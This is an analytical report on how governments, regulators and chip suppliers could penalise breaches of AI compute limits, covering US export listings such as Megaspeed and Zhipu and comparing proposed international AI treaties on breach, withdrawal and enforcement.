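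When a developer rents compute, the cloud provider may also be a suspect. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rented Nvidia chips to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, an arrangement that Washington allowed for years. An Alibaba subsidiary, Apex, also gave Megaspeed millions of dollars in capital, according to Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*. Alibaba may have been an ordinary customer if Megaspeed kept the chips in its data centres, but if Megaspeed smuggled them into China, investigators would need to know whether Apex took part or only financed the business. Both companies deny wrongdoing.

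The Chinese government's role is also unclear. American officials disagreed about whether Chinese intelligence had recruited a former Megaspeed executive, and the attorney general said investigators had not reached a conclusion, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

Technical monitoring can answer only some of these questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes tools, such as chip logs and power sensors, that inspectors could use to check what a data centre had trained. To find out who ordered the training, inspectors would probably need business records, whistleblowers, interviews or intelligence. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, but the success of these programmes would depend on how many people knew and how loyal they were.

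Baker and colleagues also suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. Governments could then penalise a cloud provider that hid its customer records, without first having to prove what its customers had done.

### From a warning to an asset freeze

The United States has several penalties for foreign companies, which differ greatly in severity. No law requires it to use them in order.

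| Measure | Who decides | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1260H list of Chinese military companies | Defense Department | Limits military contracts and some research funding |
| Chinese military-industrial companies list | Treasury | Bars Americans from trading in the company's shares |
| Entity List | A committee of several departments | Requires a licence, usually refused, for American goods, software and technology |
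| Asset freeze | Treasury or State Department | Blocks property under American control and bars Americans from nearly all dealings |

The Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its Section 1260H list of Chinese military companies in June 2026. Avcıoğlu (2026), in *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD to list of firms*, says such a listing may precede tighter trade or investment restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (2026) warns that listed companies face a greater risk of coming under the Treasury's investment ban.

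The Entity List is the measure most directly relevant to AI chips. Officials can list a company if they have reasonable cause to believe that it threatens, or might come to threaten, American security or foreign policy interests, without having to show that it broke a law or a treaty. This makes the list flexible enough to punish a breach of an AI agreement, but a company may not be able to tell in advance what would get it listed.

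In January 2025 the United States added the Chinese developer Zhipu and nine related entities to its Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security said they had advanced China's military modernisation through AI research (*Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security*, 2025). In March the Bureau (2025) added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), accusing it of trying to acquire American items to support the Chinese military. Neither listing was a penalty for training too large a model.

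Adding a company to the Entity List takes a majority vote of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, but removing one takes a unanimous vote, according to the rule in the Federal Register (2025) that listed Zhipu. A single department can therefore keep a company on the list even after the company has changed its conduct.

Entities are sometimes removed from the list. In November 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) removed one Chinese entity after reviewing additional information. The Canadian network company Sandvine is a clearer example of removal in return for changed conduct. The United States listed it in February 2024 because Egypt had used its products for surveillance and censorship, and removed it eight months later, after the company had begun withdrawing from dozens of undemocratic countries.

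A denial order bars a company from taking part in exports of American goods. In April 2018 the Commerce Department imposed one on ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company that had broken an earlier sanctions settlement. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. In July the department lifted the order after ZTE paid a $1 billion fine, put another $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and accepted outside monitors. The department also kept a suspended order that it could reactivate within the next ten years. The ZTE case was a close corporate equivalent of snapback. The order worked quickly because ZTE could not build its products without American parts.

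An asset freeze would go further than either measure, because it would also cut a company off from American banks, investors and cloud services. The president's emergency orders define the conduct that can lead to a freeze. In January 2025, for example, the Treasury froze the assets of Integrity Technology Group, a Chinese cybersecurity company, for helping state-backed hackers. To use a freeze against a developer that broke an AI training limit, the president would probably need to issue an order covering that conduct.

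### What listed developers did next

Zhipu said that its listing would not have a big effect on its business, according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big* *Business Impact*. Six months later it released GLM-4.5, a model that anyone could download. By Zhipu's account, the model uses 32 billion parameters at a time and trained on about 22 trillion tokens (pieces of text). Researchers often estimate training compute by multiplying these two figures by six:

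6 × 32×10⁹ × 22×10¹² = 4.2×10²⁴ FLOP

At the efficiency assumed earlier, 5,000 H100-equivalents could do that much training in 24 days. Zhipu went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and that month released an image model it said was trained entirely on Huawei chips. In September, its GLM-5.3 was one of the highest-scoring openly released models in a comparison published by its competitor Xiaomi. BAAI also kept releasing models after it was added to the Entity List, including RoboBrain 2.0 for robots and Emu3.5 for images and text.

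These releases show that a listing did not stop either developer, but the listings may still have had an effect, since both developers might have trained better models with more American chips. Country-wide controls already kept the best chips from all Chinese companies, so the listings added relatively little to those restrictions.

DeepSeek is an imperfect comparison to Zhipu. A government committee approved it for the list in 2025, but the administration held off listing it and more than 100 other companies to avoid a confrontation with Beijing, according to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026). DeepSeek has since released its V4 model, and Zhipu also kept releasing models while on the list.

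From 2018 to 2024, the United States added companies to the Entity List every 35 days on average (Koren and Spicher, 2026, *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*). It added none between October 2025 and late June 2026. It added Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies on 23 November 2026, too recently to judge the effect.

The scope of the Megaspeed listing is already disputed. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noted that it omits the usual footnote, included in BAAI's listing, that extends the ban to foreign-made items. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that selling Megaspeed advanced AI chips is now illegal wherever they are made, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*.

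### Subsidiaries

A listing traditionally covered only the companies it named, so a listed parent could buy through an unlisted subsidiary. The Chinese server maker Inspur did so after the United States listed it in 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*. The United States added six Inspur subsidiaries to the list in March 2025. Companies can also change their names. American officials had to update the listing for one company, Tenco, twice after it renamed itself, according to Koren and Spicher.

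In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed companies. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that stakes held by different listed companies count together, so holdings of 30% and 20% are enough. The rule also applies through chains of ownership. If a listed company owns half of a subsidiary, and that subsidiary owns half of another company, both are restricted, although the listed company's share of the second is only a quarter. But a listed company could avoid the rule by holding only 49% of a company, even if it still controlled the board.

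Koren and Spicher cite an estimate that the rule covered 20,000 additional companies in China. The rule lasted about six weeks before the United States suspended it on 10 November 2025, as part of the truce in which China suspended its new rare earth controls. The suspension was due to end a year later, but the bureau extended it through 10 January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) stresses that the rule has not been repealed and could return without further notice. Because the rule was suspended, the government had to name Megaspeed's subsidiaries one by one.

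### Fines and market bans at home

Regulators can investigate a developer in their own country more easily, but their penalties mostly concern what it publishes or sells. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market. These powers cover any developer that offers a model in the EU, so the Commission could also use them against a foreign company acting alone.

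The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk and requires its developer to assess and reduce that risk. But the Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market and does not authorise the Commission to cut off the chips used to train it.

American state laws are weaker. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to publish certain information and report serious safety incidents. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Renting H100s for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run would cost about $139 million at $2 per chip-hour, so one maximum fine would add less than 1% to that cost. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million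 for later ones.

None of these laws lets a regulator cut off training compute. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, came closer. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers renting enough capacity to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down those customers' resources quickly.

### Pledges without penalties

Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, had pledged to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company faced no legal penalty because it had set the rule itself and could change it. Its reason was competition, which makes such pledges hard to keep because a company that pauses alone loses ground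 while its competitors can continue.

California's law makes published safety frameworks somewhat more binding by letting the state fine large developers that break their own. But a developer can rewrite its framework if it publishes and explains the change within 30 days. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, might also act against a company that misled customers by secretly breaking a public promise. Neither power prevents a company from openly abandoning its commitments.

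The White House accord of September 2026 also sets no penalty for breaking it. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. An auditor could expose a broken promise, and customers or investors might then react.

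### Refusal by suppliers

Cloud and chip companies could write penalties into their contracts. A cloud contract might give a developer ten days to correct a breach found by an agreed auditor. If the developer failed to do so, the provider could cut off service in steps, but would have to restore access once the auditor was satisfied. Chip sellers have less control after delivery, but they could withhold later shipments or technical support.

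Nvidia's treatment of Megaspeed shows how quickly a supplier can act. American investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June, according to the Department of Justice (2026). The government did not list Megaspeed for another 17 months.

But Nvidia's refusal may not have worked. According to *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), an article on the conservative news site RedState, McGuire said Megaspeed kept buying chips afterwards, and asked whether the refusal covered its subsidiaries. To make a ban work, a supplier would also have to hold its resellers to it and check who owned their customers.

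Suppliers may not want to enforce such contracts against their best customers. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Google also trains competing models, so a developer it cut off could reasonably suspect a commercial motive. Cloud contracts also provide no control over a developer that owns its data centres.

### Competition law and due process

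Under American law, a company can usually choose its customers, but competitors that agree to refuse the same customer may be running an illegal boycott. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against dress manufacturers that had jointly boycotted shops selling copies of their designs. The manufacturers argued that the boycott prevented wrongful copying, but the Court held that this did not justify their private enforcement. Cloud providers that jointly cut off a developer for unsafe training could face a similar objection.

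A supplier takes less legal risk by acting alone, though a dominant one may still face legal challenges, especially in the EU. A government could reduce the risk by ordering the cutoff itself or by exempting agreements it supervises, as Congress did in the Defense Production Act. Suppliers would still need to apply the same rule to every developer, including those they had invested in.

Foreign companies have few ways to contest an Entity List decision. Alibaba called Apex's listing "erroneous" and promised to "seek all legal avenues", according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*. The company can ask the committee to reconsider, but Congress has exempted export-control decisions from the court review that usually applies to agency decisions.

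The smartphone maker Xiaomi had more success challenging a different measure, an investment ban. A federal judge blocked the ban in 2021 after finding the Pentagon's evidence inadequate. That evidence included Xiaomi's investment in AI and an award its founder had received. The government then dropped the designation behind the ban.

The European Commission must let a developer respond before fining it, and EU courts can review the decision. These safeguards protect innocent companies but take time. A developer with 50,000 H100-equivalents that kept training during a 30-day hearing would complete about half of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. If its provider suspended access for those 30 days instead, the idle chips would cost about $72 million at $2 per chip-hour, and a fair contract would need to specify who pays if the accusation proved false.

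## How proposed AI agreements treat breach and withdrawal

Governments that agreed to limit AI would have no court able to make them comply, so their treaty would have to specify in advance who decides that a state is in breach, what the other states may do about it, and what a state can keep if it leaves. No such treaty exists, but researchers have drafted or outlined several, which differ sharply on withdrawal.

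### A ban run by two governments

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote the most detailed draft. MIRI is an American group that wants to stop companies from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Members of the agreement would ban all training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre. Sixteen H100s take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, so hobbyists would rarely need permission.

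The ban gives the agreement a clear definition of breach. The draft treats unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so an accuser would not have to prove what the developer intended.

The draft agreement would limit what a state could do after withdrawal long before the state gave notice. Members would normally approve chip sales to one another and refuse them to everyone else. Sales of chipmaking equipment, even between members, would need approval from the agreement's Executive Council, which would consider the risk that the buyer might later withdraw. Scher and colleagues explain that the rules for equipment are stricter because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory could supply a state long after it left. The Council could also cap the number of AI chips that members produced each year.

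The Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and both would have to agree to its decisions. A state that suspected another of cheating would first ask for an explanation. The accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the accuser could ask the Council for an inspection, and the accused state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's decision.

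This timetable is fast for diplomacy, but a state with 50,000 hidden H100-equivalents could do about 21 times the permitted amount of training in the five days it had to answer. That estimate uses Scher and colleagues' assumption that chips train about 2.5 times as fast as in the earlier examples, mainly because of 8-bit arithmetic. The timetable is better suited to disputes over records or declared data centres, where inspectors would already be present and could report a suspicious training run while it was under way.

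If the Council found a violation, it could order closer monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", the draft's term for measures that include sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. The first two penalties would keep the state in the agreement and make another violation harder. If the agreement also treated a refusal to cooperate as a violation, as Baker and colleagues suggest, the Council could tighten monitoring without first proving what had happened inside a closed data centre.

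Except in an emergency, members would have to try measures such as trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council before using force. A state that did use force would have to publish its purpose, targets and conditions for stopping. It would have to stop once the coalition certified that the dangerous activity had ended, once the target had verifiably given up or destroyed its chips, or once the attacking state decided that the threat was over.

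Those terms are much clearer than the ones the Security Council gave North Korea in 2006, but they apply only to the use of force. The draft does not specify what a state must do to have trade sanctions lifted. That is a serious gap, because a government under sanctions is more likely to bargain than one under attack.

### Leaving without the chips

The draft's withdrawal article copies the NPT's wording about "extraordinary events" but requires 12 months' notice instead of three. During that year, the departing state would have to help the other parties certify that it could not build dangerous AI after leaving. It would have to send abroad or permanently disable its advanced chipmaking equipment and every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents.

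A version of the draft on the website If Anyone Builds It contains the same demand. A new international agency would approve where the chips went in that version, whereas the Executive Council would do so in the version by Scher and colleagues, so the United States and China would initially decide.

The 2005 European proposals for the NPT would have taken back or frozen only what a departing state had received from abroad. The MIRI draft would also cover chips and machines the state had made itself. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes further than the withdrawal terms they found in existing treaties.

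A state might give notice of withdrawal and then refuse to hand over its chips. The article does not make withdrawal depend on certification, so the state could still leave a year later. Until then, the other members could treat the refusal as a breach, and the draft would let them use force even after the state had left. But the long notice period would help them only if inspectors kept control of the chips. Without inspectors, the state with 50,000 chips could do about 1,500 times the permitted amount of training at the same speed before its membership ended.

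Scher and colleagues cite North Korea as a state that penalties failed to stop, and suggest stronger barriers. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chip clusters. Chips could require regular approval from several countries to keep running. Members could also put their most important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew. The withdrawal article includes none of these measures, though the monitoring rules would allow remote shutdown as one way to enforce compliance.

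### A shorter exit and an end date

Finke considers a different reason for withdrawal. He imagines that China and the members of NATO have agreed to limit training, and that a country outside the agreement then acquires enough chips to catch up. The members need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead. He recommends four months' notice, based on the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far.

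Finke's four-month notice period would protect a state that had a good reason to leave, while the 12 months in the MIRI draft would protect the other parties if a state left for a bad reason. A treaty would probably have to use the same period in both cases, since every departing government would claim to have a good reason. Existing treaties set different periods. The NPT requires three months' notice (Finke incorrectly says six), the 1991 START treaty on nuclear arms required six, and the Outer Space Treaty requires a year. Four months would be shorter than most of the notice periods in a study of 86 agreements that Finke cites.

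The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has signed, also keeps a withdrawing member bound until the end of any war it is fighting when its notice period runs out. The same rule in an AI agreement would bind a government when it was most tempted to build military AI, though it would also be least likely to comply then.

Finke also proposes that the agreement expire after five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the training limit. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it expire.

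If limits expire without an extension, one government could probably end them by refusing to extend them, unless the members had agreed to let a smaller group decide. The MIRI draft has no end date, and the Executive Council would have to agree to any change, so the United States or China could keep the ban in place by refusing to relax it. As with the snapback clause for Iran, the rule for what happens when governments fail to agree matters a lot.

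An end date also gives developers something to wait for. Finke warns that they could prepare for large projects before the limits expired. Meanwhile, better training methods would weaken the limits. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold each year, as in the earlier example, the reduction over five years would be a factor of:

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243

At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in the fifth year could achieve what would have taken 2.4×10²⁶ FLOP at the start, more than the largest runs of 2024 used. A compute limit alone would therefore not stop AI from improving, as Finke accepts, so the MIRI draft would also restrict research into better training methods. But a forbidden experiment by a few researchers is much harder to detect than a large training run, so governments would struggle to agree that anyone had broken the research rules.

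### Chips in return for inspection

Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, his "NPT for AI", each member would regulate its own AI developers, and an International AI Agency would check that it did so properly. The agreement would not ban large training runs. Only states that met the agency's standards could import large numbers of advanced chips. A state that fell short would lose its supply, which the members could restore once it complied again.

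The same test therefore determines when a state loses access and when it regains it, so the state would always know, at least in principle, how to get access back. The scheme either allows access or denies it, but exporters could add intermediate steps. Belfield mentions chips with deliberately slow connections, which are hard to combine into a large training cluster. Exporters could sell these to a state barred from buying normal chips.

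| | Scher and colleagues | Finke | Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main limit | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP | No training above an agreed limit | No chip imports without approved regulation |
| Main cost of a breach | Loss of hardware, sanctions, then force | Damage to reputation | Loss of chip imports |
| How the limit ends | The Executive Council agrees to change it | Members agree on conditions, or the term runs out | The state passes inspection |
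| Notice before leaving | 12 months | Four months | None set |
| What happens to a leaver's chips | It must remove or disable them | It keeps them | It keeps them but cannot import more |

Belfield argues that chips are hard to stockpile because newer chips soon make old ones uncompetitive. This supports his own scheme well, since its members would keep training and a state without new chips would fall behind them. It would only weakly support a ban like MIRI's, because a state could still use old chips to exceed a fixed limit.

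He expects American allies to set up the agency without China at first, partly because they fear Chinese spying. He also expects some countries, perhaps large chip buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, to call the scheme unfair, as others have called the NPT. He answers the charge that it would antagonise China by pointing out that it would offer China a way to regain access to advanced chips, which American export controls do not. That offer was more attractive when he proposed it in 2024 than it is now that Beijing is discouraging its companies from relying on American chips.

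### When staying is the better choice

Aarne and Petrie, who propose building rules into AI chips, analyze whether agreements between states would be stable, meaning that each state expects to do better by complying than by defecting. They compare agreements in which the hardware only verifies what states do with ones in which it also enforces rules, and conclude that agreements could be stable under reasonable assumptions.

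A simpler calculation with invented numbers shows what such stability depends on. Suppose staying in the agreement is worth 1 to a state. Leaving and building a powerful AI system first is worth 3, but there is a chance *r* that the system causes a catastrophe, which is worth 0. If other countries stop the state before it succeeds, it is left with *L*, a low number when their penalties are severe. If *s* is its chance of success, the state will stay when

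1 > *s* × 3 × (1 − *r*) + (1 − *s*) × *L*

| State | Value if stopped (*L*) | Chance of catastrophe it expects (*r*) | It stays if its chance of success is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized state | 0.2 | 10% | 32% |
| Great power | 0.8 | 10% | 11% |
| Great power that fears AI more | 0.8 | 50% | 29% |

To deter withdrawal, the other parties need at least a 68% chance of stopping the mid-sized state and at least an 89% chance of stopping the great power, because sanctions hurt the great power less. Fear of the technology can make up for much of this difference. A government that put the chance of catastrophe above two-thirds would stay even if it were certain to succeed, because winning would be worth less than 1, the value of staying.

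Suspicion can break the agreement. If the great power in the second row came to believe that a rival was cheating, staying might be worth only 0.8 to it, the same as leaving and failing. It would then leave for even a small chance of success. Inspections therefore help by discouraging cheating and by reassuring each side that staying is safe. Better training methods would also threaten the agreement, because they would let a state succeed with fewer chips. Rules built into the chips would make success less likely.

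Aarne and Petrie list the simplifications in their model, including its basic treatment of what states want and its all-or-nothing choices and outcomes. The example above makes the same simplifications. In practice, governments can cheat a little, or hide one data centre while declaring the rest. Graduated sanctions are most useful against such small breaches, but neither the model nor the example includes them.

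### Penalising a great power

The Security Council could not sanction the United States or China as it sanctioned North Korea, because both can veto its resolutions. Under the MIRI draft, both would also have a veto on the Executive Council, which would have to approve every challenge inspection by consensus. Either government could therefore block an inspection of its own secret sites.

Scher and colleagues try to reduce this problem by having each government run its own verification, using satellites, intelligence agencies and all the data the agreement's inspectors collect. A member with credible evidence could also take Protective Actions without the Council's permission, and the Council would review them afterwards. This avoids the veto, but neither government could sensibly threaten to bomb the other's data centres over a late declaration or a slightly oversized training run.

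Finke assumes that material penalties would matter little to the great powers and that they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. This may be too pessimistic about the United States and China, since each has already restricted exports that the other needs and then eased the restrictions as part of a bargain. Restricting chips and rare earths would give them penalties stronger than a complaint but short of war. But these penalties would also hurt the country imposing them, and both governments have used them in disputes unrelated to AI safety.

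The most believable penalty is the collapse of the agreement itself. If China resumed large training runs, the United States would almost certainly do the same. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so Washington would have little time to wait for sanctions to work. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, any member could end the treaty for all by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. The threat of an arms race did not keep Japan in, because its government thought it would do better without the limits.

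Mid-sized states that import their chips and have no veto are in a much weaker position, because they could lose their supply if the United States, China and their partners acted together. Scher and colleagues believe such a coalition could persuade most countries to join and hold back the others. They also think that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Sanctions could do more in that time than in six months, especially if they began before the country had built up a large stock of chips.

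A mid-sized state backed by a powerful one would be harder to penalise. China protected North Korea in the Security Council for years, and Russia and China now protect Iran. On a Council of two, either member could block a formal finding against a smaller country it supports.

### Exit terms and the decision to join

Governments may refuse to join an agreement they can leave only by giving up their chips. Their views on the benefits and dangers of AI could change within a few years, and Finke expects them to want a realistic way to leave. He adds that a state with too little freedom under an agreement is more likely to violate it.

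The MIRI draft deals with this partly by putting countries that stay out at a disadvantage. They would struggle to buy chips and could face Protective Actions if they tried to build superintelligence, while members could keep using their chips under inspection. A country that imports its chips might well decide to join. These incentives are weaker for the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute, and for China, which makes some of its own chips, but the agreement could not begin without both countries.

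Negotiators could let a state that had kept the rules keep its chips after leaving if it accepted continued inspections, while a state in breach would have to give them up. That would reward states for complying until they left and make the agreement easier to join. But the departing state would still have working chips and could expel the inspectors later.

### Racing and the use of force

Severe penalties can make a state more dangerous once it has left. In the example above, the others' harshest measures leave the mid-sized state with 0.2. If nothing it does will ease those measures, it has nothing more to lose by training a forbidden model, and even a tiny chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile. Suppose the others offer enough relief to raise its position to 0.7 if it stops. It would then continue only if it thought its chance of success was above 20%.

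An agreement needs an offer of sanctions relief as well as a threat, and the MIRI draft includes no such offer at the sanctions stage. The offer would also have to be believable, because a government that had watched Iran lose its relief in 2018, and again in 2026, might decide to finish its AI model before negotiating.

The draft allows force against a state that does not stop. Scher and colleagues argue that an open threat deters better than a vague one, and that a written rule can restrain the attacker. Their text forbids attacks meant to take territory or change a government, and requires attackers to limit harm to civilians where practical. Members would promise not to retaliate against a justified strike.

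The draft bases the right to strike on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which covers self-defence. Many international lawyers doubt that the article allows a state to attack before a threat is imminent, and training a model is not an armed attack. States outside the agreement would not have accepted its rules, and the Charter overrides conflicting treaties.

Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025 among their precedents. The strikes damaged Iran's facilities but left inspectors unable to account for its enriched uranium. An attack on a data centre could have a similar result, since the developer might already have copied its model elsewhere. Attacking a nuclear-armed country could also start a nuclear war. The threat of force is therefore credible mainly against the mid-sized states that sanctions can already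 reach.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have agreed to almost none of the measures in these proposals. The dialogue and incident channel they announced in September 2026 do not limit training, provide for inspections, or penalize either government for leaving.

Scher and colleagues describe one way to reach a full agreement in stages. The first stage would include a joint declaration on responsible AI and a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets. In the second, the two governments would set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems, and notify each other before large training runs. They would not negotiate a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP until the third.

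The incident channel comes early in that plan. Advance notice of large training runs would be a natural next step, and the penalty for failing to give it could be mild and require no vote in any council. If one government stopped reporting its runs, the other could stop too, until the first resumed.
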